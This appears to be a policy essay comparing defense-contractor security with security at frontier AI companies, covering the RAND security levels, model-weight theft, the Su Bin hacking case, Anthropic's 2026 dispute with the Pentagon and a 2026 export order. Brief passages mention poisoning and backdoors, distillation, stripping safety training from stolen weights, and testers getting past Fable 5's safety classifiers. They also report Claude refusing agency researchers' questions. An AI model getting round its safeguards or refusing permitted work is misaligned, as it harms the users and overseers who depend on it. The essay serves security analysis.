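# How frontier AI companies differ from defense contractors, and which defense security practices still fit them

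## How defense contractors are secured and what AI companies have to protect

Defense contractors are private companies that develop and build weapons and military equipment for governments. In the United States, the largest contracts go to defense primes, companies that hold the main contract for a weapon system and manage its subcontractors. For example, Lockheed Martin is the prime for the F-35, a stealth fighter that the United States and several of its allies fly. Defense contractors hold military secrets, so federal rules control who may own the companies, who may do secret work, where that work happens, and which foreigners may receive the results.

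Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their security practices come from the commercial software industry. Some researchers, former insiders and policy analysts now propose securing them the way the United States secures its defense contractors, because they expect foreign intelligence services to want a leading AI model at least as much as an aircraft design. Whether that can work depends on what the contractor rules require and what an AI company would use them to protect.

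### The rules around the F-35

Contractors that handle classified information are subject to the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which President George H. W. Bush set up by Executive Order 12829 in January 1993. The program's operating rules are in Title 32, Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency, inspects most of these contractors.

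A company enters the program through a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may have access to classified information. A government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that specific work requires the access; the company cannot apply by itself. A firm that makes an F-35 component, for example, gets its clearance because Lockheed Martin or the F-35 program office needs it to have access. The firm then signs a security agreement with the Defense Department, discloses its foreign ties, and appoints a facility security officer and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. Both appointees and the firm's senior manager must hold clearances. Each classified contract comes with a form that specifies what classified information the work involves and how the firm must protect it.

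The facility clearance covers the company, but every engineer who touches classified F-35 work also needs a personnel clearance. The process starts with a long questionnaire about money, foreign contacts, drug use and past conduct, followed by a government investigation. Automated checks of public and financial records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Only US citizens qualify, apart from a narrow exception for foreigners with rare skills. A cleared engineer may still see only what the job requires, a rule known as need-to-know. For example, someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on the landing gear is not entitled to data on how the aircraft appears to enemy radar. The Pentagon also limits access to its most sensitive programs to people on separate lists.

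DCSA also looks at foreign ownership, control or influence. A foreign-owned firm can still do classified work. BAE Systems, Inc., which makes the F-35's electronic warfare system, has a British parent and works under a special security agreement. The agreement puts cleared US citizens on its board as outside directors and limits what the parent may learn or decide about classified work. In stricter arrangements, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to American proxies or trustees.

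Contractors must also do classified work in an approved place. For the most sensitive intelligence, they use a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room that meets a government standard for walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing. Nobody may bring a phone inside. Computers that process classified files run on networks with no connection to the public internet. The government must authorize each system before the contractor switches it on, and a significant change can require a new authorization.

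Most of the documents an aircraft program produces are unclassified. Drawings, test procedures and maintenance manuals often count as controlled unclassified information, which a contractor may keep on ordinary business computers with internet access. Clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules, covers this material. It requires contractors to apply NIST SP 800-171, a catalog of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (110 in the version Pentagon contracts have used). They must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, and put the same clause into any subcontract that involves such data. For years contractors vouched for their own compliance, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's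 newer scheme for checking them.

Export law adds a last set of controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, apply to everything on the US Munitions List, including technical data. Lockheed Martin needs government authorization to send an F-35 drawing abroad or to show it to a foreign engineer in Texas. ITAR treats permanent residents as US persons, so it is looser on this point than the clearance rules. Items with both civilian and military uses fall under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country is called a deemed export. A foreign government that buys the F-35 must promise not to pass the aircraft, its parts or its data to anyone else without US consent. The United States can also remove a partner from the program. It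 expelled Turkey, which supplied parts for the jet, in 2019 after Turkey accepted a Russian air defense system that US officials thought could collect data on the F-35.

Export law binds a company whether or not it sells to the government, but nearly everything else on this list applies only to companies that sign a government contract. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the nonprofit research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI security rules tied to federal purchasing would reach only the developers that choose to do business with the government, and that overly strict terms could drive those developers away. A firm with millions of commercial customers can sell elsewhere, unlike a firm that makes stealth coatings.

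### What Su Bin and his partners took

These rules have not kept the F-35's data in the United States. The best public evidence comes from the prosecution of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*, he admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to break into protected computers in the United States, including Boeing's in Orange County, California. His partners were Chinese military officers. The three described their results in reports to the Second Department of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*.

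Su emailed the hackers the names of people, companies and technologies to target. After one hacker got into a company's network and sent him a list of its folders, Su marked the files he wanted. The hacker copied them, and Su translated some into Chinese. The hackers got in by ordinary means, and Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) quotes an FBI agent describing a general strategy of emailing a link to malicious code and waiting for someone to click. To cover their tracks, they worked through relay servers in France, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to Defense News' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty of spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016). In their emails, they also claimed to control a file server at another defense company, and they included lists of 32 US military projects and 80 engineers and program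 staff.

Most of the data known to have been stolen concerns the C-17, a military transport aircraft that Boeing makes. One email contained a 1,467-page directory of 50,000 files on the aircraft's production, performance and testing, according to the criminal complaint cited in Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014). In an affidavit quoted by The Register (2014), an FBI agent found that a similar long listing matched the folders on Boeing's computers in detail, and concluded that the data had come straight from Boeing's systems. The same article reports about 220 megabytes of material on the F-22, another stealth fighter. The group also obtained an F-35 flight test plan, an internal company document that Su translated before he passed it on, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage and the Chinese government*. The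 Justice Department's announcements name Boeing but no other company, so they don't identify whose network the F-35 plan came from.

The total amount the hackers stole is less certain than the news coverage suggests. Courthouse News, citing the complaint, reports 630,000 files and 65 gigabytes on the C-17. The prosecutors' later filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), gives 85,000 files, which is the number one of the hackers claimed to have stolen. Nextgov attributes the 65 gigabytes to the accomplices' own claims as well, and people who hope to sell stolen data have a reason to exaggerate. The Washington Free Beacon's *China Hacked F-22, F-35* also describes Chinese thefts of F-35 radar data and engine schematics, but that claim is about Chinese espionage in general, and the Su Bin case does not prove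 it.

For sentencing, the prosecutors valued only seven C-17 technical orders, which are official manuals. The Air Force colonel in charge of the C-17 program multiplied pages by hours per page by $200 per engineering hour and arrived at $1,875,020, or $1,527,200 on the most cautious assumptions about 2010, the year of the theft. An expert for the defense, who had not looked at the manuals, arrived at $742,177.50. These figures all estimate the cost of writing the manuals. The court did not need to determine what they were worth to the Chinese air force. The government recommended 57 months in prison and the defense recommended 30. Su received 46 months and a $10,000 fine.

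Nextgov reported in 2014 that there was no evidence of classified information in the Boeing data. If so, the clearances, SCIFs and isolated networks may all have worked as designed, and the hackers bypassed them by taking unclassified manuals from the business network. The breach is not evidence against DFARS 252.204-7012, because the Pentagon issued the first version of that clause only in November 2013 and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet NIST SP 800-171. ITAR did apply, because at least one of the manuals contained data on the US Munitions List. That gave prosecutors a charge to bring years later, but an export licensing rule does not stop hackers from stealing data.

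An AI company most resembles the part of Boeing that lost its files, the part with email accounts, internet connections and thousands of ordinary users.

### What an AI company has to protect

Most security proposals start with a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that hold its abilities. According to RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), training a model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and unpublished technique, with reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who gets the weights can skip all of this and needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and computers for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

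The C-17 files were much less immediately useful to a thief than model weights are. Su had to identify which of 50,000 files were interesting, and an aircraft industry with its own factories, alloys and engines then had to apply them before they could improve an airplane. Stolen weights can be used the day they arrive. The thief can also strip out the developer's safety training, as Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, pointed out in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). The defender's one advantage is the size of the weights, which run to terabytes for a leading model, many times the 65 gigabytes that Su's partners boasted of. RAND relies on this to make copying easier to notice and to slow down.

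Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, are too small for size to protect them. Thiergart notes that they can be a couple of lines of code and considers them harder to secure than weights. A person can memorize them. RAND makes the same point about architecture and adds that many more people need to know it, from the researchers who look for improvements to the engineers who make the model run efficiently. RAND therefore limited its report to weights, as the more tractable problem. People often overlook this limit when they cite the report's security levels. A company could meet a high level and still lose its best ideas to a competitor that hires a few key employees.

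Developers often can't keep training data secret, because they scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from dealers, so the greater worry is tampering. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements for the strongest level of protection, lists a model's inputs among the assets to guard because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the attacker can trigger later. Weapons makers also fear sabotage, but Thiergart thinks the fear should grow as AI systems take over AI research. She argues that if two countries are level at that point, a covert act that slows one of them by a few months could decide the contest, and it would be worth attempting even if the rival had nothing left to steal.

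AI companies also have to protect their customers' data, including the questions customers type, the contracts and medical records they upload, and the source code they let the model edit. A prime defense contractor holds sensitive customer data too, but its customer is usually a government that wrote the rules for handling it.

Of these assets, the running service is the strangest to a defense contractor, because the company must defend it while keeping it open to strangers. Customers' software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Someone can misuse the model through the API without stealing anything, or collect enough answers to train another model on them and give it some of the original's abilities, a technique known as distillation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore counts a model's outputs among the things to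 protect, even though they are what the company sells.

### Five security levels

People in the field compare protections on a scale introduced in a 2024 RAND report, which runs from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and had the experts estimate how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each level is the protection that should stop the corresponding class. For each level, the report gives a benchmark that lists the minimum measures a system would have, including everything in the levels below it.

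| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures that the benchmark adds | Defense or federal cloud standard included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor login | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Hardened interfaces to the weights, insider threat program, two independent layers of security | NIST SP 800-171; later CMMC Level 3 |
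| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | FedRAMP High, for cloud systems with sensitive federal data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

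The last column places the catalog of rules for a contractor's unclassified files at SL3, where the expected attacker is a criminal gang or an angry employee. In the F-35 case, Su Bin's partners worked for a state, but they still got in with a malicious link, because a state has no reason to use its best tools where a simple one will work. An AI company that adopted only the contractor rules for unclassified data would reach SL3 at most, since the benchmark also includes many measures specific to model weights. To reach SL5, it would need something like the protection the government gives its most sensitive intelligence.

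In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community. SL5 is meant to stop attackers whose operations the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* compares to the work of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge and budgets of up to $1 billion. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that companies do not publish the information.

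The upper levels are also less well supported than the scale implies. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few tens at most and others calling such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. The levels are a useful vocabulary, but SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses about which attacks will fail.

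### The argument over military-grade security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI developers like weapons makers in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that AI secrets would soon deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber, but that companies were guarding them like ordinary office software. The measures he proposes come mostly from classified government work. Researchers would hold clearances and work in SCIFs, data centers would have no outside connection and be as well guarded as military bases, and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, would keep testing the defenses. He wants the same protection for data centers that serve customers as for those that train models.

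His main argument is that only a government can investigate people intrusively before they start work and threaten them with prison if they leak, and that only intelligence agencies know what other intelligence agencies can do. He reports that an unnamed security expert thought that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its first priority. One anonymous estimate is thin support for so large a program. His list of past hacks also includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and the new system would add AI researchers to those files.

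He is more persuasive about the cost. He concedes that a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security loses ground to its rivals, but argues that if every American company accepts it, the country keeps most of its speed and its lead. This reasoning holds only if the rule binds all of them at once. A contractor regime would not do that if developers could leave it by declining federal work, so his argument really supports legislation.

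Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about the harm that government secrecy does, reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. His *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), published on the website War on the Rocks, proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated. Intermediate models would be subject to mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, with state-enforced secrecy for assets such as weights. Only high-risk models would come under near-military rules: government-audited data centers, federal vetting of staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Arnold compares AI developers to private nuclear facilities run like technology companies. He would sort models by traits such as their capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning, but he leaves a White House task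 force to set the thresholds, which would be difficult. F-35 documents are classified according to a written guide, and it is hard to see what an equivalent guide for a model's capacity for planning would look like.

Thiergart wants the same result as Aschenbrenner. Her task force of about 40 people aims to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. But she doubts that the government's usual methods can deliver it, and she objects to almost all of the contractor rules. A very high proportion of the technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens, and some of them are irreplaceable, so a citizens-only rule would remove people the companies depend on (she acknowledges that her numbers are informal). She also argues that clearances take too long for the industry, that need-to-know rules as strict as the military's would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers would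 refuse to move to remote data centers. Nor does she think there is time to bring the whole hardware supply chain back to the United States. She would adapt what the government already has where possible and build something new for the rest.

Aschenbrenner and Thiergart disagree most sharply over need-to-know. Aschenbrenner believes that only some dozens of people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, even if thousands have access now, and he points to trading firms that keep their strategies secret although an hour's conversation could reveal them. Thiergart says such extreme separation would reduce productivity too much for an industry that has to keep innovating at a competitive pace. Neither offers measurements. The trading firms are a fair precedent for secrecy in a private company without clearances, but building and running a trading strategy may take fewer people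 than building and running a frontier model.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to an agreed position. It was written by people from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organizations, and draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. It says AI companies increasingly face threats "resembling those of defense contractors and critical infrastructure operators." As evidence, it cites North Korean operatives who took remote technology jobs under stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. It proposes adapting facility and personnel clearances for AI companies, or borrowing parts of the clearance investigation, such as checks on foreign intelligence ties, without issuing a formal clearance.

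The same paper is more hesitant about the remedy than about the threat. It notes that past government partnerships with industry worked where the government was the main developer of a technology and could require security from the start, whereas AI development began in private companies. It ranks stronger background checks tenth by cost-effectiveness and does not include them among its ten most important priorities. It also warns that overly strict personnel rules could slow research and deter the best candidates. It estimates that SL3 would take about one year, SL4 two to three years, and SL5 at least five years with active government support, which makes Thiergart's three-year goal look optimistic. Irregular sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market.

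So the people who know the field best mostly accept that the attackers are alike. That gives AI companies a reason to want protection as strong as a defense prime's, and it leaves open whether the prime's own methods would provide it. Those methods grew up around a particular kind of business, and a frontier AI company departs from it in five ways:

1. It sells to consumers and businesses worldwide, while the F-35 goes only to governments that Washington has approved.
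2. It runs its models in many data centers, so copies of its most valuable file have to exist wherever customers need answers. A contractor can keep its most sensitive files in a few accredited rooms.
3. It replaces its products within months. The F-35 first flew in 2006 and is still in production, which leaves time for a slow approval.
4. It publishes research, and its staff expect to, whereas engineers on a classified program need the government's permission to describe their work in public.
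5. It sells access to a capability instead of delivering a finished weapon to one government, and every answer it sells gives the buyer a small sample of what the model can do.

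## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the question of who the customer is

Lockheed Martin and Anthropic have both sold to the Pentagon, but only Lockheed depends on it. That dependence matters because companies accept most of the security rules for contractors in order to win or keep government work. In 2026, the Pentagon demanded a contract term about how the military may use Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused. The dispute that followed shows how much pressure the government can put on an AI company with thousands of other customers. Because the term did not concern the model's security, the dispute is better evidence about bargaining power than about AI companies' willingness to accept security rules.

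### Lockheed's customers and Anthropic's

Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its legally required annual filing, describes the company's principal customers as US government agencies and allies, and its *2025 Annual Report* gives total sales. Anthropic's numbers come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, made public in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* give its revenue and customer counts, and ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* gives its largest customers' share of revenue. The shares of revenue from foreign markets and subscriptions come from Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report published before the prospectus became public.

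| In 2025 | Lockheed Martin | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $75.0 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Main buyers | US government, 72% (the Pentagon alone, 63%) | Businesses that pay by use; subscriptions bring in under 20% |
| Foreign buyers | Most of the remaining 28%, chiefly allied governments | About a third of revenue |
| Largest source of revenue | The F-35, 27% | Two unnamed customers, 12% each |

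The F-35's share comes to about $20 billion a year, and every buyer of the jet is a government: the United States, seven partner countries, and 12 others that buy through the US foreign military sales program. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 30, 2026. Its two largest customers in 2025 each paid about $550 million, nearly three times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

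Anthropic's 2026 figures, including revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, are best treated as unaudited, because a US prospectus must include audited accounts only for full years. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, so it has no public prospectus to compare. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, but that figure is also unaudited.

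### From a $200 million contract to a ban

Anthropic had been an eager supplier. It says it was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks, a deployment it announced in June 2024. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that in July 2025 Anthropic was one of four American AI companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. It lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models.

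Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from a federal appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26.

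On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In the post announcing the order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, he accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. The same day, Hegseth said he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He made the formal determination on March 3 under two laws, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

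The Pentagon took a while to remove Anthropic's models. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers' models, Fortune (2026) reported. As of May 1, it already had agreements to use technology from Google, xAI and six other companies in its classified systems.

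Anthropic challenged both designations in court and won one case. In August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the Title 10 designation. Lin called it unlawful retaliation and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products, Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation two to one.

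The two results depended partly on motive, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin read the Title 10 law to require a bad motive and found that Anthropic had none, and the appeals court did not dispute either point. The majority held that FASCSA has no such requirement, though the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it did.

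On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing in their brief that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.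 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the department's reasons on CNBC on November 20. He said Anthropic's terms forbid the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers. He argued that Claude is a risk to that supply chain if neither they nor the department can use it for their work. He described the terms much more broadly than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion, and he did not explain the difference.

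In court, the government relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that an operation the department was considering would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports two facts that weaken the government's case: Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it.

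Anthropic said it prohibited the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians. It prohibited their use for mass domestic surveillance because it considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

A weapons maker has no comparable say in how its products are used. Lockheed, for example, does not choose the F-35's targets. According to Lockheed's annual filing, the government can also end a contract whenever it likes, impose final terms on work that started without a full agreement, and let competitors use intellectual property that Lockheed developed with public money. By contrast, agencies buying commercial software are generally supposed to accept the license that the maker offers the public, provided it is lawful and meets the government's needs. Anthropic had sold Claude as a commercial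 product with negotiated limits, but the Pentagon wanted the same freedom to use it that it has with weapons it buys.

A company that sells its model's answers to customers it doesn't know protects the model partly by keeping control after the sale. It updates the model, trains it to refuse some requests, and cuts off customers who break the rules. In its ruling, the D.C. Circuit accepted that this control can make the company a risk to a military customer. The former officials warned that no developer can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Their warning is fair for any safeguard that can make a model refuse an order, because the majority's reading does not require bad intent. It goes too far for measures that only secure the model, since better protection for the weights would not stop a commander from using it.

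### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $14 billion in February 2026, according to the news aggregator Particle News. If the Pentagon had spent the contract's full $200 million in one year, that would have been 1.4 percent of the run rate, or about five days' revenue. The agreement was for two years, so the realistic annual share was about half that. By the start of June, the run rate had reached $47 billion, and the $200 million ceiling was 0.4 percent of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter. At that pace, Anthropic earned the contract's full value in a little over a day.

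Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster without the designation. The company claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that cites Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has awarded damages. Harris and Cho write that contractors became more cautious about Claude while public adoption surged. Still, Anthropic refused its largest potential military customer and then raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the contract's ceiling, when it listed its shares on November 19.

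A prime contractor that lost its main program would be in far more trouble. Lockheed would lose more than a quarter of its sales without the F-35, and nearly two-thirds without the Pentagon. It could not make up the difference by selling stealth fighters to other customers, because it needs Washington's permission for every foreign sale. McDonnell Douglas, once one of the largest American makers of fighters, agreed to merge with Boeing in December 1996, a month after the Pentagon dropped it from the competition to build the aircraft that became the F-35. The lost competition was not the only cause, since its airliner business was also failing. But McDonnell Douglas had lost only the prospect of a program and still had other fighters in production.

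### Security duties that depend on the contract

Mitch and colleagues expected that security rules tied to government contracts would not cover developers that decline federal business, and Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can afford to decline it. If the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic keep its model weights on isolated computers or employ only American researchers, instead of demanding "any lawful use," the company might have had a financial reason to refuse. At Anthropic's size in February, a measure that reduced its sales by 2 percent would have cost more than the contract could pay.

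The penalty for refusing makes this worse, because when the government excludes a supplier, it also gives up the contracts in which it could have written security terms. In May, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model as "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software vulnerabilities. So the department was worried about one of Anthropic's models while cutting the business ties through which it could have asked for better protection. The government does have powers that don't depend on a contract, such as the export controls it placed on two Anthropic models for part of June.

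Contract terms would still apply to developers that want military work, and many seem to want it, given the eight companies with classified agreements. Those companies may value access to the Pentagon for reasons other than revenue, such as prestige or influence over policy. But rules that covered Google and xAI and not Anthropic would fail to cover some of the most capable models, and a foreign intelligence service could target those instead.

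### Pressure through contractors and cloud providers

The government can also pressure a supplier through its customers. FASCSA allows an agency to exclude a source from subcontracts as well as prime contracts, so a company that writes software for the Army may have to remove Claude from what it delivers. Anthropic looks very exposed to this because cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which distribute its models this way, all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the department could make them choose between the military and Anthropic, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue would be at risk.

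The designation does not seem to go that far. After receiving the Pentagon's letter in March, Anthropic argued that the designation covers Claude only when a customer uses it as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and not everything else that customer does. Anthropic has an interest in a narrow reading, and it was describing the Title 10 law behind the designation that Judge Lin later struck down. But Steptoe describes the surviving designation similarly, as an exclusion from the supply chain for the department's contracts. On that reading, Amazon can still sell Claude to a bank.

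The dispute can lead customers to avoid Anthropic even where the law allows them to use its models. Anthropic's prospectus warns that customers may delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection, however the litigation ends, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins. A contractor with both military and civilian projects may find it simpler to drop Claude from all of them.

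Designation is a serious answer to the claim that an AI company can just walk away, but it only lets the government punish a supplier by taking away customers. It can't make the company vet its staff, isolate its weights or report a break-in within 72 hours. The threat of designation might persuade a small developer to accept such duties, though it probably looks weaker now that Anthropic has been designated and kept growing. Amazon and Google could write security terms into their own agreements with Anthropic, and they would have much more leverage than the Pentagon had. But both are large shareholders in Anthropic and compete with it, so they would not be neutral enforcers.

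### Firms that sell to both markets

Many defense contractors have civilian customers too. Boeing builds airliners as well as military aircraft, and Lockheed makes some commercial helicopters. Microsoft sells office software widely and runs cloud systems for the Pentagon. Prime contractors and AI companies therefore differ only in degree, and the government does not always have little influence over a company when it provides a small share of the company's revenue.

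Microsoft is the best example of a company quickly giving the Pentagon what it wanted even though the Pentagon is a minor customer. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, supervised by American escorts who often lacked the expertise to check their work. Within days, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers for those systems. Agreeing was easy because Microsoft could limit the change to the systems the Pentagon used and leave the rest of its business alone.

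Boeing can similarly put cleared staff and restricted networks around a military program while its airliner engineers work under ordinary commercial rules, because an airliner and a stealth aircraft have different secrets. An AI company can run a separate copy of its model for the government, as Anthropic did, but that copy's abilities come from the same training and research as the commercial model's. Contract rules for the government's copy would do little to protect those abilities, because a spy could steal the commercial copy instead.

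## The Fable 5 export order and a worldwide customer base

Export law applies to Anthropic whether or not the company works for the government. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used that law to require Anthropic to get a license before any foreigner, anywhere, could use either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the order on June 30.

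Defense primes routinely work under rules about foreigners without shutting down a product. The order is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether an AI company can do the same. It is imperfect because Anthropic had only hours to comply, too little time to build checks that a company with a year's notice could build.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only organizations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing program could use it, to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers found them. Fable 5 was the public version, and Anthropic added classifiers to it, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

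Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a way past the safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on June 11 in a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

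Amazon has declined to describe its conversations. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

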